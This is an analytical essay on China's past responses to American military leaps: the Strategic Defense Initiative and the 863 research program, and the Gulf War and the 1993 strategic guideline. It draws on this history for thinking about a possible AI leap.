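# How China Has Responded to American Military-Technological Leaps, and What That Implies for AI

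## How a state can answer a rival's military leap, and who decides in China

Since the early 1980s the United States has several times made a military leap, showing or announcing a technology that China could not match at the time. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, part of it in space. In the 1991 Gulf War American forces hit single buildings in Iraq from a great distance. The United States later built missile defenses for its homeland, made more use of military satellites, and developed the ability to attack computer networks. This history matters again because the next leap may come in artificial intelligence (AI). A common reading of it is that China answers with asymmetric counters, meaning different and usually cheaper weapons aimed at the stronger side's weak points, and does not resort to preemption. Whether that reading is right depends a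 good deal on how one defines these terms and on who in Beijing decides.

### The possible answers

One option for a government that sees a rival pull ahead is to do nothing, and this can be a considered choice. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study of first strikes in American policy, describes a joint paper that officials from several American agencies wrote in October 1963, a year before China tested its first nuclear bomb. They concluded that a Chinese bomb would pose no substantial military threat and would mostly sharpen existing quarrels.

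More often the lagging state builds something. It may emulate its rival by building the same kind of weapon, as Germany did when it laid down battleships of the same type after Britain launched the Dreadnought in 1906. Copying or stealing a design is a shortcut to the same end. Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project passed the design of the American plutonium bomb to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb, in 1949, followed it closely. An asymmetric counter tries to reduce the effect of the rival's weapon without matching it. In *Shifts in Warfare and Party Unity*, the political scientist Taylor Fravel (2018) gives the example of the 1999 Kosovo war, where simple measures such as camouflaging tanks could blunt NATO's precision weapons. Fravel suggests that states that feared air strikes might have studied the camouflage more closely than the bombs.

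A state can also try to negotiate or threaten a rival into giving up the new capability. The Kennedy administration pursued a nuclear test ban with Moscow partly because it hoped a treaty would put international pressure on China's bomb program. Nikita Khrushchev told the American negotiator that he was not particularly concerned, since the Chinese bomb was years off. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a limited treaty in August 1963, but China tested its bomb fourteen months later. Coercion short of war had worked better in Cuba in 1962, when the United States got Soviet nuclear missiles removed with a naval blockade, the threat of an invasion, and a private concession on American missiles in Turkey.

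The last option is force. Five days before the signing of the test-ban treaty, the Pentagon official William Bundy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff for a plan to attack China's nuclear plants with conventional weapons. The Joint Chiefs replied in December that such an attack was feasible, and recommended considering the use of nuclear weapons. Neither Kennedy nor his successor Lyndon Johnson ordered an attack. States often consider several responses seriously before settling on one. Within about a year, Washington had tried diplomacy against the Chinese program, asked for plans to strike it, and come close to accepting it.

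### Preemption and preventive attack

An American strike on those plants would have been preventive, not preemptive. In RAND's terms, a state preempts when it believes that an enemy is about to attack and wants to strike first rather than second. It attacks preventively when no attack is imminent but it wants to fight sooner rather than later because it expects the balance of power to shift against it, for instance because a rival will soon have a powerful new weapon. The standard case of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor in Iraq was preventive, as was the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003.

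The strategist Colin Gray (2007), in *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, calls a war preemptive if the enemy has already decided on war. A preventive war is a war of choice, which Gray describes as "shooting on suspicion." Urgency does not make a preventive war preemptive. In 1981 Israel believed that it had to strike Iraq soon or lose the chance, but no Iraqi attack was imminent, and RAND counts the raid as a classic preventive attack. A strike on a rival's AI laboratories to stop them from finishing some decisive system would also be preventive.

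The Bush administration's 2002 National Security Strategy used "preemption" to cover threats that were not yet imminent, and much discussion of China uses the word just as loosely. In the strict sense, preemption is very rare. RAND calls the 1967 war arguably the only unambiguous preemptive war in a century. The claim that China has not preempted an American leap is therefore nearly trivial, especially since no American attack on China was imminent when these technologies appeared. The claim worth testing is that China has neither launched nor seriously considered a preventive attack.

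It is harder to say how surprising such restraint would be. RAND describes preventive wars as far more common than preemptive ones but still fairly rare in recent history. Gray thinks fear of a worse future is nearly always among the motives for war, which may be true but is a much looser test of which wars are preventive. RAND's account of how leaders decide is more useful here. They weigh how certain they are that the enemy will otherwise attack, and how much better off they would be if they struck first. To remove the threat from a nuclear-armed state, an attacker would probably need to destroy all of its nuclear weapons, except in the most desperate circumstances. RAND was considering American options, but China has never come near being able to do this to the United States, and a Chinese attack on some other American technology would leave the United States able to retaliate with nuclear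 weapons. That is a reason to expect restraint from Beijing that doesn't depend on a special Chinese way of war.

Military writers also use the term "operational preemption", which means forestalling an enemy's move within a war already under way. An example would be a PLA strike on American airfields during a war over Taiwan, before the aircraft there could join in. Plans for such a strike would be poor evidence that China is willing to start a war over a new technology.

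### Who decides in Beijing

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed wing of the Chinese Communist Party, not a national army. Fiona Cunningham, a University of Pennsylvania political scientist who wrote a book on China's non-nuclear strategic weapons, told the podcast ChinaTalk in March 2025 that the American equivalent would be one of the two parties having exclusive control of the military.

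The party commands the PLA through its Central Military Commission (CMC), which the top party leader has always chaired. Officers largely develop the strategy for conventional war. The CMC has assigned the drafting of new military strategies to its own general office or to the General Staff Department, which was the PLA's central staff until a 2016 reorganization. According to Fravel, civilians have little direct say, although the party leader approves the strategy as CMC chairman and can influence the judgment of who China's main opponent is.

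The product of this work is a strategic guideline, China's national military strategy. Mulvenon and Finkelstein, in *China's Revolution in Doctrinal Affairs*, an edited volume on the PLA, treat it as the closest Chinese counterpart to the American National Military Strategy. It has four parts, which the guideline of 1956 illustrates well:

- The strategic opponent, in that case the United States.
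- The primary strategic direction, or the region where the war would turn: the northeast.
- The basis of preparations, meaning the form of war to expect: a surprise American landing from the sea.
- The basic guiding thought for using force: hold fortified positions near the coast and drag the invader into a long war.

China has adopted nine guidelines since 1949, all of them in peacetime. Fravel counts those of 1956, 1980 and 1993 as major changes because they required the PLA to acquire forces and skills it did not have. The 1993 guideline followed the Gulf War. The others refined an existing strategy, except the 1964 guideline, which came from Mao Zedong's intervention.

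Fravel argues that China makes a real change in military strategy only when another country's war reveals a shift in how states fight and the party leadership is united enough to leave military affairs to the officers. A divided leadership can leave even an obvious threat unanswered. China faced a clear threat from the Soviet Union from 1969, but the Cultural Revolution and its aftermath had split the leadership, and the PLA did not get a strategy that Fravel regards as a real change until 1980. That eleven-year delay is a reason to doubt that China will react promptly to every American advance.

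The party has never delegated nuclear strategy to senior officers. Party leaders have shaped it together with civilian scientists and weapons designers. Top leaders also reserve the authority to use other weapons with direct strategic effects. Cunningham knows of one partial exception, in cyber operations before about 2014.

Very few people now hold these posts. At the end of October 2026 the CMC had two members, Xi Jinping and General Zhang Shengmin, who also holds a post overseeing military discipline, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). Xi had purged the other generals. Further down, acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to fill many senior posts, as CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported in August. Fravel defines disunity as splits among party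 leaders over policy and authority, so a purge of generals does not in itself qualify. But it leaves Xi few senior officers to delegate to, so the older pattern, in which the staff drafts and the leader approves, may be a poor guide to a decision Beijing has to make soon.

### No first use

When China tested its first nuclear bomb in October 1964, it pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. This no-first-use pledge rules out a preventive nuclear attack, but China can strike first with conventional missiles, or attack satellites and computer networks, without breaking it.

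Cunningham gives several reasons for the policy. It set China apart from the superpowers and perhaps made its bomb less of a challenge to them. China could also hope to exhaust a conventional invader because of its size, but size offered no such hope in a nuclear war. Military officers have no power to change the policy, and even civilian leaders would find changing it awkward because it came from Mao. The policy also helps explain what Cunningham calls strategic substitution, which means using non-nuclear weapons to make the threats of escalation that other states have made with nuclear ones.

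Experts disagree about how firmly the pledge would hold in a war. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who took part in the ChinaTalk interview, agreed that it constrains the PLA but pointed out that in a grave crisis the civilians who can change the policy would be in charge. If Xi believed that the regime's survival was at risk, he might have reason to strike first. Cunningham answers that a missile force that has planned and trained only for retaliation would have to depart far from its doctrine to do anything else.

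The documents Cunningham has found support this up to a point. In the early 2000s, Chinese strategists argued intensely over attaching conditions to the pledge. Leaked teaching materials from the missile force discuss lowering the nuclear threshold as a signal to an enemy, but they contain no campaign for using nuclear weapons first if the signal failed. One missile officer did ask in a dissertation what such a campaign might look like, and his options included a nuclear explosion in space. Cunningham has no comparable evidence about more recent debates. Other scholars have found evidence that China's missile force now practices launch on warning, which means firing after detecting an incoming nuclear attack but before it lands. Between 2014 and 2016, some of the Chinese experts Cunningham interviewed began to question whether launching on warning would violate the pledge.

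### Four questions and the evidence for them

The American leaps since 1983 can be compared on four questions: what Beijing saw, as distinct from what Washington thought it was showing; what triggered a decision; what China then built and how long it took; and whether the leadership considered using force.

Scholars disagree about the second question. Fravel emphasizes the lessons of other countries' wars. Cunningham puts more weight on political crises with the United States, which showed Chinese leaders that they had too little bargaining power. She calls this a leverage deficit. If she is right, this matters for forecasting, because Chinese experts might study a new American technology in journals for years before a dispute made it urgent. Horowitz doubts that the particular crises mattered so much, and argues that others would have had much the same effect if those had not occurred.

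The evidence comes from what the party and the PLA have allowed to be published and what Chinese experts have been willing to tell foreigners. Party and army presses publish leaders' selected works and biographies, which preserve parts of speeches and some meeting dates. Officers have written memoirs. PLA academies produce textbooks and journals because a large military has to teach its own people. A state that wants to deter others must also disclose something about its weapons and how it might use them, although such statements may be exaggerated. Cunningham added more than 200 interviews to these sources for her book.

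Such material needs careful handling. The PLA's operations regulations are classified, and Mulvenon and Finkelstein warn against treating a textbook as official guidance or the positions in a debate as its outcome. Their example is *Zhanyixue*, a standard textbook on campaigns that appeared in May 2000, a year after new regulations came into force. Its writers must have worked while other officers were still finishing the regulations, and the book leaves out the newest campaign principles. Some Chinese military books exist mainly because officers need publications and publishers need sales. Cunningham says that researchers have no revealing documents on nuclear doctrine from the last two decades. Even the names of senior officers can be hard to establish. In November 2026 observers worked out who commanded the PLA's regional theaters from the insignia and seating at a meeting in Beijing,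 as The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) reported.

Open sources cannot supply China's war plans or the exact performance of its weapons, and Cunningham regards what leaders were thinking when they made their choices as fundamentally unknowable. These gaps make the fourth question the hardest to answer. RAND could reconstruct Bundy's request of July 1963 because the American government has since declassified the cables and memoranda, though one historian believes that a section on military sanctions against China was still secret. Beijing has released no such files. If a Chinese leader had asked the generals in 1983 or 1999 for a similar plan against an American program, outsiders would probably not know, so the lack of any mention of preventive attack in Chinese sources is weak evidence that nobody proposed one. The first three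 questions are easier because satellites, test ranges and budgets leave traces that a government cannot fully hide.

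## The Strategic Defense Initiative and China's 863 research program, 1983–1986

On March 23, 1983, Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars." The speech mentioned neither space nor China, but many SDI designs relied on weapons in orbit. The United States never built the missile shield. China responded mainly with the 863 program, a broad research effort that gave priority to civilian uses and ran for thirty years.

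### What Beijing feared

Missile defense is a much bigger problem for a small nuclear force than for a large one. If a shield stops nine out of ten warheads, a country that fires 5,000 still lands about 500, while a country that fires ten lands one on average and may land none. China had launched its first intercontinental missile only in 1980 and had very few.

Chinese analysts may have worried most about a Soviet missile shield, not an American one. *Views of Chinese Military and Civilian Analysts on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (2023), an archive's summary of a study from the 1980s, describes their fear that a Soviet system would neutralize China's small deterrent. The U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency's *China's Views on Arms Control and Proliferation Issues*, from about 1988, similarly says that Beijing opposed SDI because it expected both superpowers to build up their defenses,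 which would force China to spend heavily on new missiles and on ways to penetrate those defenses. SDI therefore threatened China partly because it might prompt the Soviet Union to expand its own defenses.

The analysts expected to have 20 to 30 years to develop countermeasures, and they saw some political benefits in the meantime. SDI had pushed the Soviets back into arms control talks, and Moscow's preoccupation with stopping it gave China a chance to improve relations. At the United Nations and the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, China sought European and Third World support for a ban on weapons in space, but it was wary of siding too closely with Moscow.

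Some of the analysts also worried that the Soviet Union might use force against the United States or a deployed SDI system, so they had evidently considered the possibility of a preventive attack by Moscow. No known source shows anyone in Beijing proposing that China launch one. There was also little to attack, since SDI in these years consisted mostly of plans and laboratory work.

China's scientists worried instead that SDI research would produce new technologies and China would have no share in them. Some wanted to join a European or Asian research consortium. According to *A Place for One's Mat*, a history of China's space program (Kulacki and Lewis 2009), others suspected that missile defense was partly a cover for Washington's real purpose, which was to advance American technology and the American economy.

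### The scientists' letter

Soon after Reagan's speech, government agencies, industrial departments and research institutes began meeting to discuss a response. Their experts argued for almost three years without agreeing, so nothing changed. One camp wanted a national high-technology program, and the other wanted to keep to modest projects with quick returns until the economy was stronger. China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei* (2021) recounts that the aerospace ministry held a symposium in Qinhuangdao in July 1985, with possible responses to SDI on the agenda. The rocket engineer Ren Xinmin argued there for a Chinese space station, which he regarded as a symbol of true global power.

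Four senior scientists, all veterans of the nuclear weapons program, finally went around the bureaucracy. According to the Chinese outlet Kankanews, the effort began one night in February 1986, when the radio engineer Chen Fangyun visited Wang Daheng, an optics specialist, and the two talked until morning. Wang Ganchang, a nuclear physicist, and Yang Jiachi, an expert in space technology, joined them in signing a proposal. According to *863计划* (Liu 2019), a magazine history of the program, Wang Daheng wrote the text and spent more than a month revising it, though that barely fits with a first conversation in February. The scientists argued that China should start following new technologies at once with whatever money it could afford, because waiting ten or fifteen years to become richer would be too late, and nobody would sell it the technologies that mattered.

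Wang Daheng had once shared an office with Zhang Hong, who was now the son-in-law of Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader. Through him the letter, dated March 3, reached Deng directly. Deng replied on March 5. Many accounts treat this reply as his approval of the program, but Gewirtz (2019), in *The Futurists of Beijing*, quotes a fuller text in which Deng told Premier Zhao Ziyang to consult experts and come back with suggestions. Deng did want a decision without delay. It took about seven months:

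- On March 8 Zhao met Song Jian, head of the State Science Commission, and asked for a preliminary plan by August. Song ran the study together with Ding Henggao, who headed the commission for defense science and industry.
- In April some 200 experts began work and soon split over whether the program should concentrate on military technology. Deng stepped in on April 6 in favor of technology with both uses, with civilian applications first.
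- On August 18 the State Council, China's cabinet, reviewed the plan.
- On September 25 Zhao sent Deng a version with fifteen projects.
- On October 6 Deng endorsed it and sent it on to other party leaders. The Politburo's Standing Committee approved it that month.
- On November 18 the government issued the plan. Its name, 863, comes from the year and month of the letter.

Neither of the explanations that scholars have offered for Chinese military decisions fits this sequence well. Fravel's theory requires a foreign war that has just revealed a new way of fighting, and the other explanation requires a crisis with Washington that exposes a leverage deficit. Neither had occurred. Instead, four well-connected scientists brought the question to Deng. Published accounts also say that the State Council and the Politburo made the decision, not the CMC, and it did not involve a new strategic guideline.

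The plan covered biotechnology, spaceflight, information technology, automation, energy, new materials and advanced defense. The scientists' letter had listed lasers instead of defense. Zhao wanted researchers from different fields and institutions to work together, because he feared that the usual vertical chains of command would waste the money. Du (2019), who was chief scientist of the laser panel, writes in *“两弹一星”和工程科技的创新发展* that panels of scientists from several institutions made the technical decisions, while government departments set the strategic aims and provided support. The military kept a share of the administration. Under later rules, the *国家高技术研究发展计划（863 计划）管理办法*, the science ministry led the program but divided its management with the PLA's General Armaments Department.

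### The budget

Histories of the program usually give its budget as 10 billion yuan, a sum that astonished the four scientists. Kulacki and Lewis compare it to half of China's defense budget for 1986, and Kankanews to a twentieth of all state spending that year. The comparisons are compatible, but both set a multi-year total against a single year's spending. Xinmin Weekly (2019), the magazine that published Liu's history, reports that the leadership expected the work to take about 15 years. CERNET's *High-tech sector to get cash injection* (2001) includes a figure for the state's actual spending, which a science ministry official gave at a press conference that year.

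| Amount in yuan | What it refers to | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Wang Ganchang's estimate of what was needed | Kulacki and Lewis |
| 200 million a year | Wang Ganchang's estimate, in Chinese accounts | Kankanews; Xinmin Weekly |
| 10 billion | Authorized in November 1986 | Kulacki and Lewis |
| 5.7 billion | Spent over the first 15 years | CERNET |
| 15 billion | Planned for 2001–2005 | CERNET |

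Wang more likely requested 200 million a year, or 3 billion over 15 years, since 10 million would hardly have paid for fifteen projects. The state authorized more than three times that total but spent 5.7 billion, a little over half of what it had authorized. That averaged 380 million a year, or about 2 percent of the 1986 defense budget. The 5.7 billion may leave out the military projects, because the ministry that reported it did not run the whole program. Even so, 863 was a much smaller commitment than the comparison with half a defense budget suggests.

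### Star Wars or a technological revolution

Western writers often describe the 863 program as China's response to SDI, or "Star Wars." The official account, *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)* from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, describes the scientists as responding to a worldwide "new technology revolution" and does not mention SDI. What the scientists sent to Deng supports both versions. Their one-paragraph cover letter named the Star Wars plan and the reactions it would set off around the world, but the proposal itself opened with the technological revolution. Liu mentions SDI alongside Europe's Eureka research program and a Japanese plan for science and technology.

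Gewirtz has the best evidence that the 863 program had broader origins than the Strategic Defense Initiative. The American futurist Alvin Toffler lectured in Beijing in January 1983, two months before Reagan announced the initiative. In his book *The Third Wave*, Toffler argued that an information society was replacing the industrial one. Zhao took up this idea in a speech to officials that October, suggesting that China might skip some stages of industrial development, and he set up research groups to work out how. In March 1984 the State Council approved an agenda whose most prominent examples were microelectronics and bioengineering, and Zhao brought several of the same people into the 863 program. The program's spending reflected his priorities, with nearly a third going to biotechnology and about a quarter to information technology.

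The official history is still unreliable about who did what. Zhao lost power in 1989 after opposing martial law, and party historians then gave Deng the credit. A widely used version of Deng's March 5 note leaves out Zhao's name. But the internal documents Gewirtz uses mostly support the official history's account of the program's motive.

SDI is still part of the program's history. Gewirtz pays little attention to it, but Kulacki and Lewis show that experts within the bureaucracy were debating a response to Reagan for almost three years before the letter. On March 22, 1986, Zhao told the officials in charge that China was already researching space weapons and that the new program should use the staff and resources from that work. It is unclear when the research began, so it may have been a reaction to Reagan or may have predated his speech.

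The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China Takes Another Step Forward in Space*, which draws on recent Chinese histories, concludes that China was responding to what it took to be the motives behind missile defense, not to any particular American capability. That seems right. Reagan's speech gave advocates of a large program an urgent argument and probably mattered most for the work on space and lasers. But Zhao had been building a technology policy since 1983 and would probably have wanted a program of this kind anyway. The program also funded biotechnology, which is hard to explain as a response to missile defense.

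A broad program could still have a strategic purpose. In spring 1987 Qian Xuesen, the father of China's strategic missile program, told colleagues to prepare for a century of "intellectual warfare." *China's Techno-Warriors* (Feigenbaum 2003) introduces its history of China's weapons scientists with this remark. People like Qian found it hard to separate economic from military competition in technology.

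### What the program produced

The clearest result was in space. A committee of experts began planning in February 1987 and chose a space station as the goal, then argued for years about how to get astronauts there. In a scoring exercise in July 1988, a space shuttle beat a simple capsule by 84 points to 83.69, but the committee eventually recommended the capsule. Opponents thought that a poor country had better uses for the money. The Politburo's Standing Committee approved the plan only in September 1992, after an aerospace official had once again used Deng's relatives to get around the bureaucracy. China put its first astronaut into orbit in October 2003, twenty years after Reagan's speech.

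Laser research nearly ended when critics questioned whether it was worth continuing, but it survived a national review. Du calls its progress by 1999 historic but doesn't give the performance of any laser. In computing, China's Ministry of Science and Technology reported in 2006 that the program had produced the Kylin server operating system and the country's first homegrown 64-bit general-purpose processors, including the Loongson. Liu credits 863 with laying the foundations for high-speed rail, 5G and the J-20 fighter, a list so broad that it is hard to tell how much the program itself contributed.

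China does not seem to have rushed to build weapons against the shield. Around 1988 the Defense Intelligence Agency judged that developing and deploying new nuclear weapons was not a priority for Beijing, which had moved more than 70 percent of its nuclear ministry's resources into civilian goods and nuclear energy. This makes sense because the United States had announced a shield but not built one. Chinese engineers had no known weaknesses to exploit, and they believed they had decades to find some. Building a larger force would have meant spending heavily to counter a system that might never exist, while training scientists and equipping laboratories was useful either way.

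The usual description of China's responses therefore only partly fits this case. There is no sign of preventive attack, but 863 was closer to emulation than to an asymmetric counter, though China copied rich countries' investment in research rather than the American weapon. In 2001, long after Washington had dropped Reagan's original design for SDI, Beijing announced that it would spend more on 863 in the next five years than it had in the previous fifteen.

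## The 1991 Gulf War and the new military strategy of 1993

Unlike Reagan's missile shield, which never got beyond research, the weapons of the next American leap worked in a war that China's leaders could watch on television. On January 17, 1991, an American-led coalition began bombing Iraq, which had invaded Kuwait the previous August. After nearly six weeks of air attacks, the coalition's ground troops drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in about 100 hours. In January 1993 the CMC adopted a strategic guideline for wars of this kind, and the guidelines of 2004 and 2014 refined it.

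### What the war displayed

The coalition began by destroying key parts of Iraq's air defense system with cruise missiles and stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, while heavy jamming disrupted communications. *China's Post-Cold War Challenges and the Birth of its Current Military Strategy* (Lai, 2016) cites Chinese air defense specialists who concluded that Iraq could no longer organize a nationwide defense and that the effectiveness of its air defenses fell almost to zero. PLA analysts also counted about 70 satellites supporting the coalition. Guided weapons made up only about 8 percent of the munitions the coalition used, but reportedly accounted for 40 percent of the high-value targets destroyed.

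American losses were also strikingly low. Many analysts had predicted 12,000 to 30,000 American deaths, but fewer than 400 Americans died, according to Tsukamoto's Japanese study of the war, *軍事における革命（RMA）の萌芽としての湾岸戦争*. The Iraqi army was no weaker than China's, soldier for soldier. The National Interest's *What Scares China's Military* (2014) points out that the Iraqis had more combat experience than the PLA and somewhat better technology.

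The war also contradicted what the PLA believed about air power. In Korea, American aircraft had broken up large Chinese offensives, but bombing did not cut off supplies to communist front-line troops there or in Vietnam. The PLA concluded that a large army could disperse, dig in and outlast an enemy whose public would tire of the war. Lai says the PLA therefore paid little attention to strategic air campaigns. In Iraq, however, air attacks crippled a large, dug-in army before the ground war began.

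In the 1980s, civilian researchers in China's defense industry had already studied the wars in the Falklands and Lebanon and the American raid on Libya, and warned that surface-to-air missiles were rapidly losing their effectiveness. By 1988, a few PLA researchers with engineering degrees were calling for an overhaul of the army's concept of war. The Gulf War gave this minority an example that their superiors could hardly ignore. Thirty years later, in *China-US rivalry*, the Shanghai military expert Ni Lexiong told Liu Zhen of the South China Morning Post that the war had shocked the Chinese into realizing they were decades behind in everything from theory to equipment.

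General Liu Huaqing, a former navy commander who oversaw weapons development on the CMC, wanted the PLA to abandon Mao's idea of relying on China's vast territory and population, and to write an entirely new strategy. He wanted this even though China could have attributed part of the American victory to favorable conditions. Tsukamoto lists several: the end of the Cold War let the United States concentrate its forces on Iraq, the terrain suited air attack, and Saddam Hussein underestimated his enemy. Liu himself told one seminar that the Americans could not treat the Chinese as they had treated the Iraqis.

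### The studies of 1991 and 1992

In early March 1991, days after the fighting stopped, the CMC ordered an army-wide study of the war and of possible countermeasures. Fravel reconstructed the decision from leaders' papers and generals' memoirs. He finds that the officers soon agreed that high technology was becoming decisive in battle, that China's next war would probably be a "local war" of this kind, limited in area and aims, and that the PLA was badly unprepared for it.

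Jiang Zemin, who had become party leader in 1989 and then CMC chairman, joined the discussions in June. He said that China lagged far behind in weapons and that in some areas "the gaps are increasing." In a speech of December 2002, excerpted in O'Reilly's *Informationize the Army* (2002), he said that he had proposed research conferences on the war. Leaders often exaggerate their own roles, but Jiang's claim is more plausible because he had studied electrical engineering and run the electronics ministry, and his selected works contain remarks from three dates that June.

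Those remarks show that China's response could have been narrower. The air defense specialists blamed Iraq's defeat on its fragile command network and its dependence on Soviet equipment from the 1960s and 1970s, which the Americans knew well. They recommended hiding command posts better and building missiles that could cope with jamming and stealth. Jiang repeated much of their analysis but also called for offensive weapons and "the essential capacity of deterrence, including nuclear deterrence." Lai infers that Jiang was unhappy with purely defensive proposals. Jiang also reminded his audience that economic development came first, which limited how much of this China could buy.

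After the first round of study, the General Staff Department reported to the CMC that the PLA should learn from the war and do more research on strategy. In January 1992 it sent another report, on China's security situation, which the chief of the general staff, Chi Haotian, linked to "correctly determining military strategy." The case for a new guideline was thus largely complete, but the CMC did not adopt one for another year.

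### The split after Tiananmen

Fravel attributes the wait to the party's divisions after June 1989, when the army crushed the protests centered on Tiananmen Square. Conservatives such as the veteran leader Chen Yun blamed Deng's market reforms for the unrest. The party's central committee met in 1990 and 1991 without agreeing on economic policy.

The quarrel drew in the PLA. Investigators found that 111 officers had breached discipline during the crackdown, and 21 faced courts-martial, including a general who had refused to carry out martial law. In January 1990 the PLA began an indoctrination campaign to keep the troops loyal to the party. Political officers gained influence, especially General Yang Baibing and his elder half-brother Yang Shangkun, China's president. Both were old allies of Deng. Their large-scale reshuffle of commands set them against the more professionally minded officers.

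Deng broke the deadlock in early 1992 by touring southern China to rally support for reform. Yang Baibing promised the army's backing. Deng had won the argument by the summer, and at the party congress in October he turned against the Yang brothers, who had helped him. Yang Shangkun retired, Yang Baibing lost his military posts, and the party formed a new Central Military Commission (CMC).

Jiang soon told the new CMC to settle on a strategic guideline, and Zhang Zhen, its 78-year-old vice chairman, took charge of the work. He had headed the PLA's National Defense University, where he organized seminars on the Gulf War as soon as it ended. Zhang Wannian, the new chief of the general staff, was responsible for drafting the guideline. His working group had to decide whom China would fight, where, in what kind of war, and how.

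On December 4 and 5, 1992, officers from the services, the missile force and the military academies met in Beijing for a symposium on strategy. They agreed that a world war was unlikely and that China should prepare for high-technology local wars. To help a poorly equipped army win such a war, Zhang Wannian proposed that China create "fists" and "assassin's maces" (*shashoujian*). The fists were highly mobile forces, especially naval, air and conventional missile units, which could rush to a trouble spot and take control. The assassin's maces were a few carefully chosen advanced weapons for subduing a stronger enemy. The term "assassin's mace" became much better known later in the decade.

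Zhang's group finished its report on December 31. The report was the basis for Jiang's speech to an enlarged meeting of the CMC on January 13, 1993. That speech formally established the new strategy, less than three months after the new CMC was formed.

### The guideline and its execution

Under the new guideline, the PLA had to prepare for "winning local wars under modern especially high-technology conditions." Jiang argued that a war would probably be a high-technology confrontation from the start, and that a country without such weapons would always be on the defensive. He made preventing Taiwan's formal independence the main task. Earlier guidelines had prepared the PLA to resist an invasion by one main enemy in a long war on Chinese soil. Liu Huaqing later described the change as a move to short, decisive operations in coastal and border regions, with a larger role for the navy and air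 force.

Nothing in the published record suggests using force to stop the United States from developing these weapons. A target would have been hard to identify, since the technology was already spread across the American armed forces. The symposium also reaffirmed the old principle that China strikes only after its enemy has struck. That principle applies to starting a war and still allows operational preemption once one is under way. The chapter on joint operations in Mulvenon and Finkelstein's edited volume has a section on preemptive strikes as a model of combat.

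The PLA spent about a decade carrying out the new strategy:

- In December 1995 the General Staff issued a new training program for the whole army. Another followed in 2001.
- In 1997 and 2003 the PLA began two rounds of cuts that removed 700,000 troops. It had 2.9 million people on active duty in early 1997, according to a Los Angeles Times report by Tempest and Farley, in *As China's New Top Gun, Jiang Faces Test With Army*. The ground forces took the largest cut, and many of their divisions became smaller brigades.
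- In 1998 it created a General Armaments Department to strengthen the design and purchase of weapons.
- In January 1999 the CMC issued new operations regulations and seven outlines for campaigns. They centered on joint operations, in which the services fight under a common plan, and on concentrated strikes against key points.

Eight years therefore passed between the Gulf War and the rules for fighting a war like it. *江澤民時期軍文關係之研究*, a study from Taiwan's National Chengchi University, describes an even longer timetable, a three-step plan that Jiang announced in December 1997. The first step alone ran until 2010 and called for the PLA to shrink, acquire some advanced weapons and train more capable personnel.

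### The adjustments of 2004 and 2014

PLA thinkers soon concluded that "high technology" was too broad a term. In *The Revolution in Military Affairs*, the defense engineer Chang (1995) argued that electronic information technology was central to the change in warfare and predicted that armies would differ mainly in how they acquired information. The 1999 Kosovo war and the 2003 invasion of Iraq persuaded China's leaders that information technology was central. In June 2004 Jiang announced that China would prepare for local wars under "informationized" conditions, an awkward translation of a Chinese word for using information technology in every part of a military operation.

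Fravel's reconstruction of the three guidelines shows how much they have in common:

| Adopted | War to prepare for | Main opponent | Main direction | Main form of operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1993 | Local wars under high-technology conditions | Taiwan | Southeast | Joint operations |
| June 2004 | Local wars under informationized conditions | Taiwan (United States) | Southeast | Integrated joint operations |
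| Summer 2014 | Informationized local wars | Taiwan (United States) | Southeast and the sea | Integrated joint operations |

China's 1993 strategy was a response to the American power displayed in the Gulf War, but China wrote it for a war over Taiwan in which the United States might intervene. Fravel lists the United States as an opponent only from 2004, and then in parentheses.

The PLA struggled to put the 2004 guideline into practice. It began drafting new operations regulations that year but never issued them. In September 2004 the commanders of the navy, air force and missile force joined the CMC, which the ground forces had dominated. But as late as December 2013, Xi Jinping said that the problems of joint command "have not been fundamentally resolved."

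The 2014 guideline seems to have served mainly to justify reorganizing the military. No new war had changed the way states fight, and Fravel sees the guideline as top-level support for the reforms that Xi announced in November 2015. Xi replaced seven military regions with five theater commands, broke up the four general departments, made the missile force a full service and cut another 300,000 troops. The guideline also gave more weight to the sea, where China had growing interests and several territorial disputes.

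Kumar (2026), in *Chinese Lessons from the US-Israel-Iran War in 2026*, traces the theater commands to the lessons of the 2003 Iraq war. If that is right, China took twelve years to build an organization based on those lessons. Kumar adds that Beijing is now watching the American and Israeli war with Iran just as closely. A further adjustment may have already come in January 2019, when Xi told the military to "implement a strategy for new conditions" (*Be Combat Ready Under the New Conditions*, Xi 2021), though that phrase alone gives little indication of what changed.

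### Why China changed its strategy when it felt safe

China adopted a new military strategy in 1993 even though Jiang described the country's regional security environment as the best ever. Most theories of military change say that a state rethinks how it fights because it faces a new enemy or has lost a war. Others point to a rival's new war plans, or to new missions such as protecting interests abroad. None of these easily explains the 1993 change.

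In Fravel's theory, China adopts a new military strategy when warfare has shifted and the party is united, even if it faces no immediate threat. A poor country has little money to waste on the wrong army, so it has good reason to study the latest war that involved a great power or a client using its equipment. If its forces fall far short of what that war demanded, it will want a new strategy. When the party is united but warfare has not changed much, the theory predicts only minor adjustments, such as those of 2004 and 2014.

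The sequence of events from March 1991 fits this well, but Lai attributes the decision to the collapse of the Soviet Union, the danger that Taiwan would declare independence, and Jiang's need to establish himself. Lai calls the tone of the January 1993 speech gloomy, although Jiang said in it that the environment was the best ever. Both descriptions can be correct, because China felt safest in 1993 only in the sense that nobody was about to invade it. Jiang also spoke of a "new cold war" with the United States and treated Taiwan as a problem that might lead to fighting.

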